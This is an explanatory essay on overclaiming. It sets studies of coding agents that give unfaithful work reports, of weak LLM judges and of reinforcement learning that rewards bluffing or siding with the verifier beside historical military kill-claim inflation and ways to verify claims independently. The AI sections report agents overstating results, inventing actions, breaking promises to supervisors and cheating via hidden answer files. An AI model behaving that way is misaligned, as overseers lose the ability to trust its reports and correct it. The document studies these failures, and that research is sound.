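Tests may differ from ordinary use, so *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had given software developers in real sessions. The study compared the claims in each report with the log of the preceding work. In 162 reports (37.24 percent), at least one claim was "unfaithful", meaning that the log contradicted or did not support it. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of reports with a false claim is probably somewhat lower.

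Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69.3 percent of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. For example, one agent added code to create some missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist when needed. But the code discarded every instruction it was meant to run, and the user saw the same errors after restarting the server. The agent had made a real change but misjudged its effect, much like a crew that hits a tank and wrongly believes it is disabled.

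Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated what the agent had done or when. Invented actions could still be common, because the sample contains only claims that a user challenged. A developer notices when an error comes back, but has no obvious way to tell that an agent skipped a file.

Users also complain of agents misreporting their work, though this evidence has the same weakness. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that an agent misreported its actions in 10.3 percent of cases. Smyth and colleagues cite a larger study by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the misalignment episodes in 20,574 coding sessions. Both figures are shares of the problems people noticed, so neither can be compared with the 37 percent of Yang and colleagues.

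### Whether language models can catch false reports

People cannot read every log, so many companies and researchers have a second language model judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench, all older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best judge reached 0.64, and many scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not help.

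Advani traces this to the agents' closing messages. Among failed runs, three of the judges were harder on those that ended in an honest admission than on those that ended in a confident claim. They gave the runs with admissions failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The corresponding AppWorld result is weaker evidence. The best judge scored 0.54, but Advani tested whether judges could separate false successes from honest failures by asking them if the agent had completed the task. The right answer was "no" for both groups, so a judge that was always right could also have scored about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are more informative, because they mean that it rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures. Advani thinks the judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only looked up information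 and changed nothing.

The logs did contain usable evidence. Advani trained a simple statistical program on words and phrases, and it scored 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen. Staff who reviewed the 10 percent of conversations it rated most suspicious would catch 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best judge. Half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms, and a program trained on airline conversations did much worse on retail ones.

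Newer models are better judges when they compare a report with the log claim by claim. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra and gave it their list of common kinds of unfaithful claim. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given the same logs and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent. The checker had some advantage, because the team whose idea of an unfaithful claim shaped its instructions also produced the labels used to score it. The result still suggests that a judge's instructions matter a great deal, and that Advani's low scores do not apply to every judge.

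### What developers and METR report

AI companies now publish some evidence of overclaiming in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and stated guesses as facts. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported that the new model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task. The company also found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state falsehoods it judged fairly harmless.

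A developer's figure for false reports can differ widely from an outside tester's. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's June card that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6 percent of the time, against 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures can be right because the tests used different tasks, but a buyer who saw only Anthropic's would expect far fewer false reports on a long review.

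According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding use. They add that OpenAI had earlier traced false claims by its o3 model to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes the GPT-5.6 card's advice that "it is important for users to supervise the agent’s work", and objects that the main attraction of a capable agent is not having to supervise it.

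METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in a May 2026 risk report that models overclaim, and described agents that had fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. Its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol concerned a different problem, cheating on tasks, but it shows how much a counting rule can change a result. METR estimates the length of software task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds about half the time. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is more than 23 times the first, whereas the stricter gunship rule in Laos cut the number of "destroyed" trucks by a little over half. METR was not wholly independent in this case either, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication,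 as METR (2026) disclosed.

None of these studies tested military work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial language models, and Hegseth promoted it for research, formatting documents and analysing video and imagery. Staff could use it to draft a status report or a damage assessment, but the announcement is not evidence that they do.

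## How rewards for success can train a model to bluff

Training that rewards attempts that look successful, as OpenAI's training of o3 did, can teach a model to make false claims without anyone intending to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a verifier (a program, model or person) assigns each one a reward. The training software then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If falsely reporting that a task is finished earns an above-average reward, the model will write more false reports.

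Training also strengthens whatever else the high-scoring answers have in common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait between generations. For a trait that shows in the answer itself, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's average level = covariance of the trait and the reinforcement

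where the reinforcement is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's reports sound certain and half mention doubts. If an update multiplies the probability of each certain report by 1.1 and of each doubtful one by 0.9, the share of certain reports rises from 50 to 55 percent. The covariance is 0.05, the same five points. If certain reports keep this relative advantage, they make up 88 percent of the total after ten updates. The verifier may have ignored tone completely, and the certain reports may have scored better only because the model tends to sound certain when its work is right.

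Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with half a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and was rewarded only for correct answers. The hints were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. In runs where they were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Agreeing with the hint had often been rewarded in those runs because the hint was often correct.

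### A sure payment against a risky one

In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when a reward will teach a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, which the verifier can confirm by running the function. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because the function might still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

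The reward pays *b* for "correct" without any check. It pays *r* for "buggy", but only if the verifier accepts the evidence, which happens with probability *p*. On a faulty function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*, while the honest answer earns *p* × *r* on average. To a first approximation, honesty survives training when

*p* × *r* / *b* > 1

With *p* = 0.7 and *b* = *r* = 1, the ratio is 0.7 and bluffing earns more. Suppose the model gives four bluffs and four honest answers to the same question. The bluffs earn 1 each and the honest answers average 0.7, so the group average is 0.85. The update makes bluffs more likely because they score 0.15 above that average, and honest answers less likely because they score 0.15 below it. If *r* rises to 1.5, the honest answers average 1.05, slightly more than the bluffs.

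The result depends on how hard the task is. If harder functions reduce *p* to 0.5, the ratio at *r* = 1.5 falls to 0.75, so a reward that keeps the model honest on easy functions teaches it to bluff on hard ones. The bomber crews' claims were also least reliable when successes were rare, but the crews were reporting honestly. For the model, the low success rate itself makes a false report earn more reward than an honest one.

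Bottman and Oblomkov also used logic puzzles, in which the model says whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. The honest answer on the puzzles they tracked was "does not follow", and the model had to support it by listing everything that does follow. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest answer on at most 20 percent of these puzzles, and as surviving if it did so on at least 60 percent.

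| Task | Starting *p* | Nearest ratio at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic puzzles, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Python functions, first model | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python functions, second model | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, either here or in two further sets of runs that started from logic models with extra training. Several of the table's figures come from a single run, and the Python results leave a wide range in which the threshold could lie.

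In the mathematics task, the answer with a guaranteed score was "I don't know", which earned nothing. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost some. The formula predicts that a model that gets 70 percent of its answers right will learn to say "I don't know" once a wrong answer loses more than about 2.3 points. Reinforcement learning therefore trains a model to give whichever answer scores best on average, with no built-in bias towards boasting. A badly chosen penalty can train it to claim ignorance on questions it would usually get right.

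### Paying for evidence or paying at random

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether checking the evidence did anything beyond setting the average reward. In some runs they replaced the verifier with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The verifier and the lottery gave the same average reward at the start. As the model's evidence improved, the verifier gave more reward, while the lottery still rewarded bad evidence as often as good.

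The comparison covered nine pairs of runs that began below the threshold. Of the nine runs with the verifier, five survived, two ended in between and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

Some of the verified runs recovered from a starting point where the simple formula predicts that honesty won't recover. On the easier logic puzzles, four runs started at a ratio of 0.95. Honest verdicts fell to between 6 and 48 percent, but the evidence in the remaining honest attempts improved. The success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07, and honesty recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. The race in the paper's title is whether honest attempts improve enough before the model stops making them, since training then has none left to strengthen. At a starting ratio of 0.93, one of two runs recovered, though the two looked alike early on.

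The race suggests rewarding verified answers generously at first, then cutting the reward once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67 percent honest in all three runs. Without the generous start, honesty under the same final reward fell to between 4 and 15 percent, then recovered to between 20 and 47 percent by the end of the runs.

"Bluffing" implies that the model still has the right answer. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training and applied it unchanged afterwards. In the collapsed models, it could still tell which statements followed and which did not, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. So the information was still there, although the answers no longer reflected it. This is weaker evidence than an officer's admission that he made a number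 up, because a classifier can find information that a model does not use when it answers.

### The early dip and the cost of overpaying

Half of the Python functions were correct, so "correct" was often the right answer. When an update strengthened that answer on a sound function, it also made the model more likely to say "correct" about a faulty one. Bottman and Oblomkov call the strength of this pull κ. An update makes the model more honest only if

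*p* × *r* / *b* > 1 + κ

with *p* weighted towards the functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. As the model settles on the right answer for the sound functions, κ shrinks and the condition becomes easier to meet.

A run just above the simple threshold can therefore become less honest before it recovers. On the easier logic puzzles, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99 percent honest to between 84 and 94 percent, then recovered to between 94 and 98 percent. With the Python functions, the runs at 1.25 fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended. A developer who looked only at the first few updates would have wrongly concluded that the reward had failed.

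In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov removed the sound functions from training. The dip disappeared, and after ten updates the model identified 92 percent of the faulty functions, compared with 26 percent when the sound ones were included. But by the thirtieth update it was also labelling every sound function as buggy.

Too large a reward for the honest verdict had a similar effect. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised 79 and 78 percent of sound functions, about as many as before training. At 3, they recognised only 45 and 52 percent, although they caught most of the faulty ones. An inspector who earns a large bonus for every fault would have the same reason to report faults in good work.

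The experiments used models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and at most 200 updates. Bottman and Oblomkov left open whether the threshold holds for larger models or open-ended tasks. They also deliberately rewarded an unchecked verdict, so the results show what such a reward does but not how often developers use one. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work.

### Models that side with the verifier

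A model can learn to bluff without knowing that a verifier exists. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a more worrying possibility, that a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the verifier rewards. This is hard to see in ordinary use because a model that tries to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever earns the reward, as long as the verifier rewards what the developers intend.

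The team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the verifier rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. Each copy then did a coding task that required a certain file-editing tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

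| How often the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the verifier rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the verifier rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |

The early and late versions came from one OpenAI training run for o3. Changing the model's belief about what would be rewarded shifted the early version's honesty by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under a verifier that rewarded honesty would have seen an improvement.

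Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across four versions from the run, the model increasingly sided with the verifier against users or leadership, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the verifier changed little. The increase was clear on some coding tasks but small or uncertain on others. None of the versions had received safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

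The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This suggests that reinforcement learning can raise scores without producing this habit, though one failed attempt on a different model does not overturn the o3 result.

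### Why a general habit spreads

One explanation for the difference between models could be how varied their training was. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes a model more likely to reason about the reward itself. Training on any kind of task can reinforce the habit of working out what the verifier rewards, whereas a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced only when that kind comes up.

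Suppose a model gets 200 training updates spread evenly over 20 kinds of task, and each update raises the odds of any habit that helped by 5 percent. A trick that helps with one kind of task gets 10 boosts, which multiply its odds by 1.6, while a habit that helps with every kind gets 200, which multiply its odds by about 17,000. The general habit could start out 10,000 times rarer than the trick and still overtake it. With only one kind of task, both would get 200 boosts and the trick would stay ahead. Real training is much less tidy, since a general habit won't help on every task and habits compete with one another.

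Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same problem. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. A developer who knows which pressure is making false reports more common can change the reward, instead of only penalising the reports that get caught.

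### How far the body count comparison goes

All these experiments were on models, so the resemblance between a bluffing model and a battalion that inflates its body count remains an analogy. The two are most alike in how they are rewarded. In Vietnam the battalion supplied the number by which its superiors judged it, and a model's own answer likewise supplies much of what the verifier scores. When the verifier reads only the closing message, its score depends on the model's account of the work, just as a colonel following a battle by radio depended on his unit's reports.

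Unchecked claims also earned rewards in both cases. Suppose a battalion commander gets the same credit for 20 enemy dead whether his troops searched the ground or he estimated the figure, and suppose they can search after four fights in ten. Then *p* is 0.4 and *r* equals *b*, so the ratio *p* × *r* / *b* is 0.4. Searching would earn more credit on average only if headquarters gave a verified body more than 2.5 times the credit of an estimated one. Superiors in Vietnam often did the opposite, sending back a low count even when the unit had counted carefully. The formula also leaves out an important risk, since a commander who searches more ground for better evidence puts his soldiers in danger.

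Selection then favours whoever claims more, as General Ewell's promotion suggests. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a similar process for AI agents. A training loop can run many instances of a model and carry into the next round only those that earned a reward. A customer may also give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. If an automated scorer checks only whether the task is complete, it rewards completion even when the agent should have stopped.

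But rewards influenced an officer through his ambitions and fears, and his conscience could resist them. Some officers reported honestly and accepted the damage to their careers. A model has no career, and training changes it whether or not it has anything like a conscience. Telling a model that its future is at stake also seems to do little. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play text games that contained planted ways to cheat, such as a hidden file with the answer. Twelve models cheated in 17.2 percent of runs on average, and the five tested at different difficulty levels generally cheated more in harder games. Warning the models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not end it.

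These results do not contradict the training experiments, because a prompt only describes a reward, whereas training changes the model after each score. Officers in Vietnam responded to both kinds of pressure, since they could see what had happened to other commanders and adjust before it happened to them.

Investigators can also learn far more about what an agent did than about what a battalion did, but the agent's log affects training only if the verifier uses it. A reward based only on the final message will reinforce a false report even when the evidence against it is stored on the same computer.

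Training is also much easier to repeat with models than war is with armies. Bottman and Oblomkov could start from the same model twice and change only whether a verifier or a lottery decided its reward, while no army can refight Operation Speedy Express under a different counting rule. But easy repetition also gives a model more chances to discover what earns a reward. Each run in Soubki and colleagues' small experiment scored 12,800 answers, while a battalion commander who reported every day for six months would have filed about 180 reports.

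Copies of one model are also more alike than officers are. If three officers each exaggerate 20 percent of the time, independently, all three will exaggerate the same event only 0.8 percent of the time. Three copies of one model may share the same weakness, which could bring the figure close to 20 percent. The copies do not behave identically, since the same model sometimes reports honestly and sometimes does not on the same assignment. Different models can vary much more than copies of one model do. In the games with a hidden answer file, Roth and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 never read the file, while Grok 4.1 Fast read it in 56.3 percent of runs.

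Finally, an agent that repairs a program usually has no enemy who gains from its mistakes. Iraqi and Serbian forces built decoys and moved wrecks, but a broken program is not disguised as a working one unless an attacker has tampered with it. Developers therefore have less excuse than a wartime headquarters for rewarding unchecked claims.

The formula suggests a way to test the comparison against military records. If credit for unchecked claims drove the inflation, units should have exaggerated most where evidence was hardest to collect. Ewell's division captured few weapons relative to the number of dead it reported, and said that its troops often could not search the ground. That fits the prediction, but an honest division would also have captured fewer weapons in such places. Telling these explanations apart would require independent counts of the dead from fights where troops could search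 the ground and fights where they could not, which the surviving American records cannot provide.

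## How to make assessment independent of the reporter

No independent count of the Vietnam dead exists, but in several other cases someone did check claims against evidence that the reporters had not supplied. An assessment can be independent of the reporter in four ways:

- The evidence comes from a source that the reporter neither produced nor selected.
- The assessor does not answer to the reporter's superiors.
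- The assessor gains and loses nothing by the result.
- Somebody fixed the definition of success before the results came in.

Few assessments have had all four. The team that surveyed Kosovo in 1999, for example, found the wrecks itself but relied on pilots to tell it where to look.

### Evidence the reporter did not choose

At the start of the Second World War, the RAF's Bomber Command relied almost entirely on its crews' word that they had reached and hit their targets. By 1941 it was fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the crew released the bombs. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet's secretariat, compare 633 of these pictures with the crews' claims.

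The Butt Report of August 1941 accepted a claim if the aircraft had come within five miles of its target. That is a generous test, since a circle of that radius covers 79 square miles.

| Crews that reported attacking | Share within five miles | Claim ratio |
|---|---|---|
| French ports | 2 in 3 | 1.5 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 | 2.5 |
| Any target | 1 in 3 | 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 | 4 |
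| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 | 15 |

The crews could see much less in the dark than under a full moon, though they were presumably just as honest. A headquarters that divided every claim by three would have recognised only half of the successes over the French ports and credited the new-moon raids with five times as many successes as they achieved.

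German records support the same conclusion. *Toward the Offensive*, a chapter in a history of the RAF, reports that between June 1941 and February 1942 crews claimed to have dropped about 6,600 high-explosive bombs on Cologne, where the Germans registered 1,100. For incendiary bombs the figures were 147,000 and 12,000, although the Germans may have missed many that burned out in fields or on open ground. Cologne was one of the easier cities to find. The photographs and the city's records could mislead in different ways, because a photograph shows where the aircraft was rather than where its bombs fell, and a city's records leave out bombs that fell in the countryside.

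After World War II, the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee checked American submariners' claims against Japanese records. Its report, *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II* (1947), drew on lists from Japan's navy ministry and shipowners, as well as captured documents, prisoners' reports, photographs and American accounts. The committee credited submarines with 1,392 ships totaling 5.6 million tons. The submarine force's compilation had listed 2,662 ships totaling 10.75 million tons, according to Alden, a retired submarine officer and naval historian.

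Those totals aren't directly comparable, because the submariners counted everything down to fishing boats and the committee left out merchant vessels under 500 tons. But small boats cannot account for much of the difference in tonnage. Even if all 1,270 missing vessels had been 500 tons, they would total 635,000 tons, about an eighth of the gap. False claims probably explain much of the rest, though Alden says the committee also wrongly left out some real sinkings.

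Alden and Craig McDonald later matched the submarine force's list with Japanese losses, attack by attack. Captains reported sinking or damaging the target in 2,668 of 4,243 torpedo attacks. The records supported 1,813 successes, which gives a claim ratio of 1.5. The captains had mistaken 971 misses for hits and 116 hits for misses.

These are real values for the error rates assumed in the earlier example of 1,000 attacks. The submarine captains mistook 40 percent of their misses for hits, twice the rate assumed for the bomber crews. Their claim ratio was still low because 43 percent of their attacks succeeded. With the same error rates and only one hit in ten attacks, their ratio would have been about 4.5. They were least reliable about damage. Alden found that 65 percent of the ships they reported as damaged were untouched, and that captains had often relied on explosions they heard but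 did not see.

Japan's anti-submarine crews overclaimed much more. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's historical office, reports that at the end of the war Japan listed 468 certain sinkings of American submarines. The Americans had lost 48 on combat operations, at most 41 of them to enemy action, so Japan claimed at least 11 sinkings for each actual one. The US Navy did not announce its submarines' successes or their safe return, so the Japanese had almost nothing to check their crews' reports against.

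Outside records can show more kills than the reporter claimed. *Toward the Offensive* credits British fighters over the Channel and northern France with 58 German aircraft between December 1940 and June 1941, 14 more than the pilots had claimed.

### Who the assessor works for

Butt worked for the War Cabinet, so nobody in Bomber Command could affect his career. The RAF's reaction shows why that mattered. According to *Toward the Offensive*, the Air Staff fully accepted the photographs but kept up cheerful publicity. Some senior commanders called Butt's statistics faulty, and within weeks the RAF's bombing directorate calculated in a paper that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns.

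Cherwell secured an independent assessment only for the question he gave Butt. In March 1942 he wrote his own paper urging attacks on German housing, and Patrick Blackett, the Royal Navy's chief scientist, judged its estimate of what bombing could achieve to be 600 percent too high. Butt's findings about past raids had to fit the photographs, whereas Cherwell's forecast depended on his own assumptions.

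The Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee drew its seven members from the services whose claims it was judging, four from the Navy and three from the Army. The two services were competing for credit, because an Army bomber could not also claim a ship awarded to a submarine. The committee had to agree unanimously, so either side could block a doubtful award. *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*, the committee's set of tables, separately lists 78 vessels that American forces had "probably" sunk. Submarines were credited with 55 of these, about 4 percent of their total.

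Rivalry would have helped little in Vietnam, where battalions and their superiors all benefited from a higher body count. It can also delay an assessment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Semifinal Verdict* reports that disputes between the services held up the Pentagon's official account of the 1991 Gulf War for three months, because its findings were likely to affect their budgets and roles.

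The Air Force commissioned and funded the Gulf War Air Power Survey as a separate account of the air war. Air Force Secretary Donald Rice conceived the project in 1991 and chose Eliot Cohen, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, to direct it. Civilians working temporarily for the Air Force ran most of its teams, which included retired officers from the other services. A committee led by the diplomat Paul Nitze reviewed the work, and its members included historians, a congressman, and retired generals and admirals. Authors could reach conflicting conclusions, and the published volume carried a disclaimer that no report necessarily represented the Air Force's view.

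The survey depended on the Air Force for its money and much of its data, but most of the people writing it did not depend on the Air Force for their next job. Cohen could return to his university whatever the survey found about Scud launchers. The Defense Intelligence Agency's director in 2025 had no such protection. It also helped that the coalition had won easily and that the survey said it was not looking for fault in the commanders. A service that had just lost a war might have been less willing to pay for the same study.

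The UN inspectors in Iraq reported to the Security Council, but Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the United States paid one of the most prominent, the former Scud analyst William Ritter. His wartime job could have inclined him to defend the American claims, but he rejected them. Other inspectors could also count the same launchers, and an assessor's imperfect independence is less of a problem when people from other countries can examine the evidence.

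Journalists have sometimes assessed air strikes themselves. For *The Uncounted*, published in the New York Times Magazine in 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five of the coalition's strikes against the Islamic State there had killed a civilian, about 31 times the rate of one in 157 implied by the coalition's figures. Residents can be mistaken or afraid to talk, and the sites were not a random sample of the whole air campaign, but neither problem is likely to explain so large a gap. The military had mostly looked for civilians in its own video and records, whereas Khan and Gopal could ask neighbours about who had lived in a house.

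### Agreeing on what counts before the results arrive

When American Patriot missiles were used against Scuds in 1991, nobody had settled in advance what counted as a success, and the Army and the Israelis who fired Patriots used different definitions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Army counted a success if a Patriot destroyed or damaged the warhead, partly burned it, or knocked the Scud off course. By that rule, Patriots succeeded against more than 70 percent of the Scuds within range in Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent in Israel. The Israelis counted only warheads destroyed in flight. Steve Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service, applying the method of the Army's first study, could find one such kill.

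The Army's figures implied that Patriots had destroyed or diverted about two dozen of the 51 Scuds they attacked. The range of estimates, from one to about 24, reflects disagreement over evidence as well as definitions. But counting diverted Scuds as successes was especially generous, because Iraq's modified Scuds were so inaccurate that many would have missed their targets anyway, and a warhead knocked off course over a city could still kill people there.

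A definition fixed in advance can also leave out something important. The Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee counted ships and their tonnage, and later accounts of the submarine war followed its figures. The standard account left out the Japanese soldiers killed by American submarines, who numbered at least 97,342 according to HistoryNet. That was more than the Army and Marines killed in their drive across the central Pacific from Tarawa to Iwo Jima. The remedy is to choose several measures at the start, because an assessor who chooses them after seeing the results can make almost any campaign look good or bad.

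### What a random sample can establish

Assessors rarely have the time or aircraft to check every claim, but they can estimate the total from a random sample. Suppose pilots claim 1,000 tanks, and inspectors check 100 of those claims at random and confirm 15. The best estimate is then 150 real kills. The 95 percent margin of error is about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the true number is probably between 80 and 220, or about 4.5 to 12.5 claims per real kill.

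That range is wide, but it rules out both the pilots' 1,000 and zero hits. Inspecting 400 claims would narrow it to roughly 120 to 180. The precision depends mostly on how many claims the inspectors check and hardly at all on how many the pilots made. With 10,000 claims, checking 100 at random would still have estimated the share of true ones to within about 7 percentage points.

The claims to inspect must be chosen at random. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are near roads and 90 of those are true, while only 60 of the other 700 are. Inspectors who check 100 claims near roads will confirm about 30 and estimate 300 kills in total, when the real number is 150. Phil Haun's visits to six of his targets in Kosovo were valuable for learning how pilots make mistakes, but he could not have estimated total kills from them because he chose sites near main roads.

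The US Air Force asks for quick feedback on a few high-priority targets, which has the same weakness because those targets are unlikely to resemble the rest. A commander would learn much more about the total from reconnaissance photographs of 100 ordinary claims chosen at random.

Sampling claims can still undercount kills. If the enemy tows away 40 percent of the wrecks before anyone arrives, 15 confirmed kills in 100 sampled claims imply 25 real ones, and the estimate should be 250. A sample of claims also misses kills that nobody claimed. About 7 percent of the torpedo attacks that American captains reported as misses had in fact hit, so an assessor who wants a total must also inspect some reported failures.

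A small sample also cannot rank units. If 20 squadrons share the 100 inspections, each gets five. If 15 percent of a squadron's claims are true, there is a 44 percent chance that none of its five inspected claims will be confirmed. Its commander would be right to object to being ranked on that result.

### When checking makes honesty pay

Random checks also change what reporters have reason to say. Let a false claim gain its reporter *g*, let the chance of a check be *q*, and let a reporter who is caught lose the gain and pay a penalty *L*. On average a false claim is then worth

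(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *L*

which is negative, so that honesty pays, when

*L* / *g* > (1 − *q*) / *q*

| Share of claims checked | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × the gain |
| 25% | 3 × the gain |
| 10% | 9 × the gain |
| 5% | 19 × the gain |
| 1% | 99 × the gain |

The formula assumes that a check always exposes a false claim. If checks expose only half of the false claims they examine, a 10 percent check rate works like a 5 percent rate, and the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain instead of 9 times.

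Large penalties also punish honest mistakes. Suppose headquarters checks 10 percent of claims and sets the penalty at 20 times the gain from a credited kill. A false claim then loses the crew 1.1 times that gain on average, so a crew does best to report only kills it thinks more likely than not. In the example of 1,000 attacks, only one honest claim in three was true, so crews who reported every kill they sincerely believed in would lose on average and soon stop reporting. Headquarters could avoid this by letting crews mark a claim "possible" for a little credit and no penalty, and penalizing only false claims marked "certain."

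In Vietnam, the weak point was probably the low chance of a check rather than the penalty, since exposure might have ended a commander's career. The people best placed to check his body count were his superiors, whose own results included it.

### Ukraine's points for filmed hits

Ukraine rewards claimed kills on a much larger scale and checks the claims. Under its Army of Drones Bonus system, or ePoints, drone units submit video of their strikes and earn points for killing or incapacitating soldiers and for destroying equipment. They spend the points on more drones and other equipment in an online government market. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," said Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, the government agency that devised the competition, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More than 400 units take part, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000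 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

When the scheme moved online, Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister, said that Brave1 would verify hits and assign the points, UNITED24 Media reported. That takes the decision out of the unit's chain of command. But Brave1 also devised the scheme and runs the market, so it has an interest in the scheme looking successful, and rejecting doubtful clips would reduce the total it can announce.

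"Verified by video" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the unit making the claim also records the video. An account reposted by MEXC describes a unit cutting its clips into a daily montage for ministry experts to check. If that is the usual practice, the reporter also selects the evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes footage in which a drone chases a tank or a soldier, a big flash follows, and the screen dissolves into fuzz. When an attack destroys the drone's own camera, the recording ends just when a reviewer most needs to see the result. Film from a second drone could show whether the target was destroyed.

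Even clear film may not establish who was hit. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (Bellini, 2026) describes Russian military channels celebrating a drone strike as the "elimination" of enemy forces until independent monitors realised that the target was a young civilian. This example is Russian propaganda, not a claim under Ukraine's scheme, but reviewers in either country face the same problem when they have only the attacker's footage.

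The scheme's definition of success is public and set before the strike, whereas the AC-130 crews over Laos had no such definition. However, the government has changed the point values. SOFX, restating a Politico report, listed 40 points for destroying a tank and six for killing a soldier. By mid-2025 a tank earned eight points, a soldier 12 by one account, and a drone pilot 25. A unit that destroyed ten tanks and killed ten soldiers would have earned 460 points under the earlier values and 200 under the later ones. The changes let the government steer pilots towards the targets it most wants hit, but they mean that scores from different years can't be compared.

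Competition probably distorts claims too. The military ranks the top drone units every month, and *Exchange of e-points for drones*, a page of the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, promotes a video of two pilots racing each other to attack Russian soldiers. Racing could lead pilots to file duplicate claims or strike vehicles that another unit had already disabled. A unit that gets false claims accepted also receives more drones, which it can use to make further claims.

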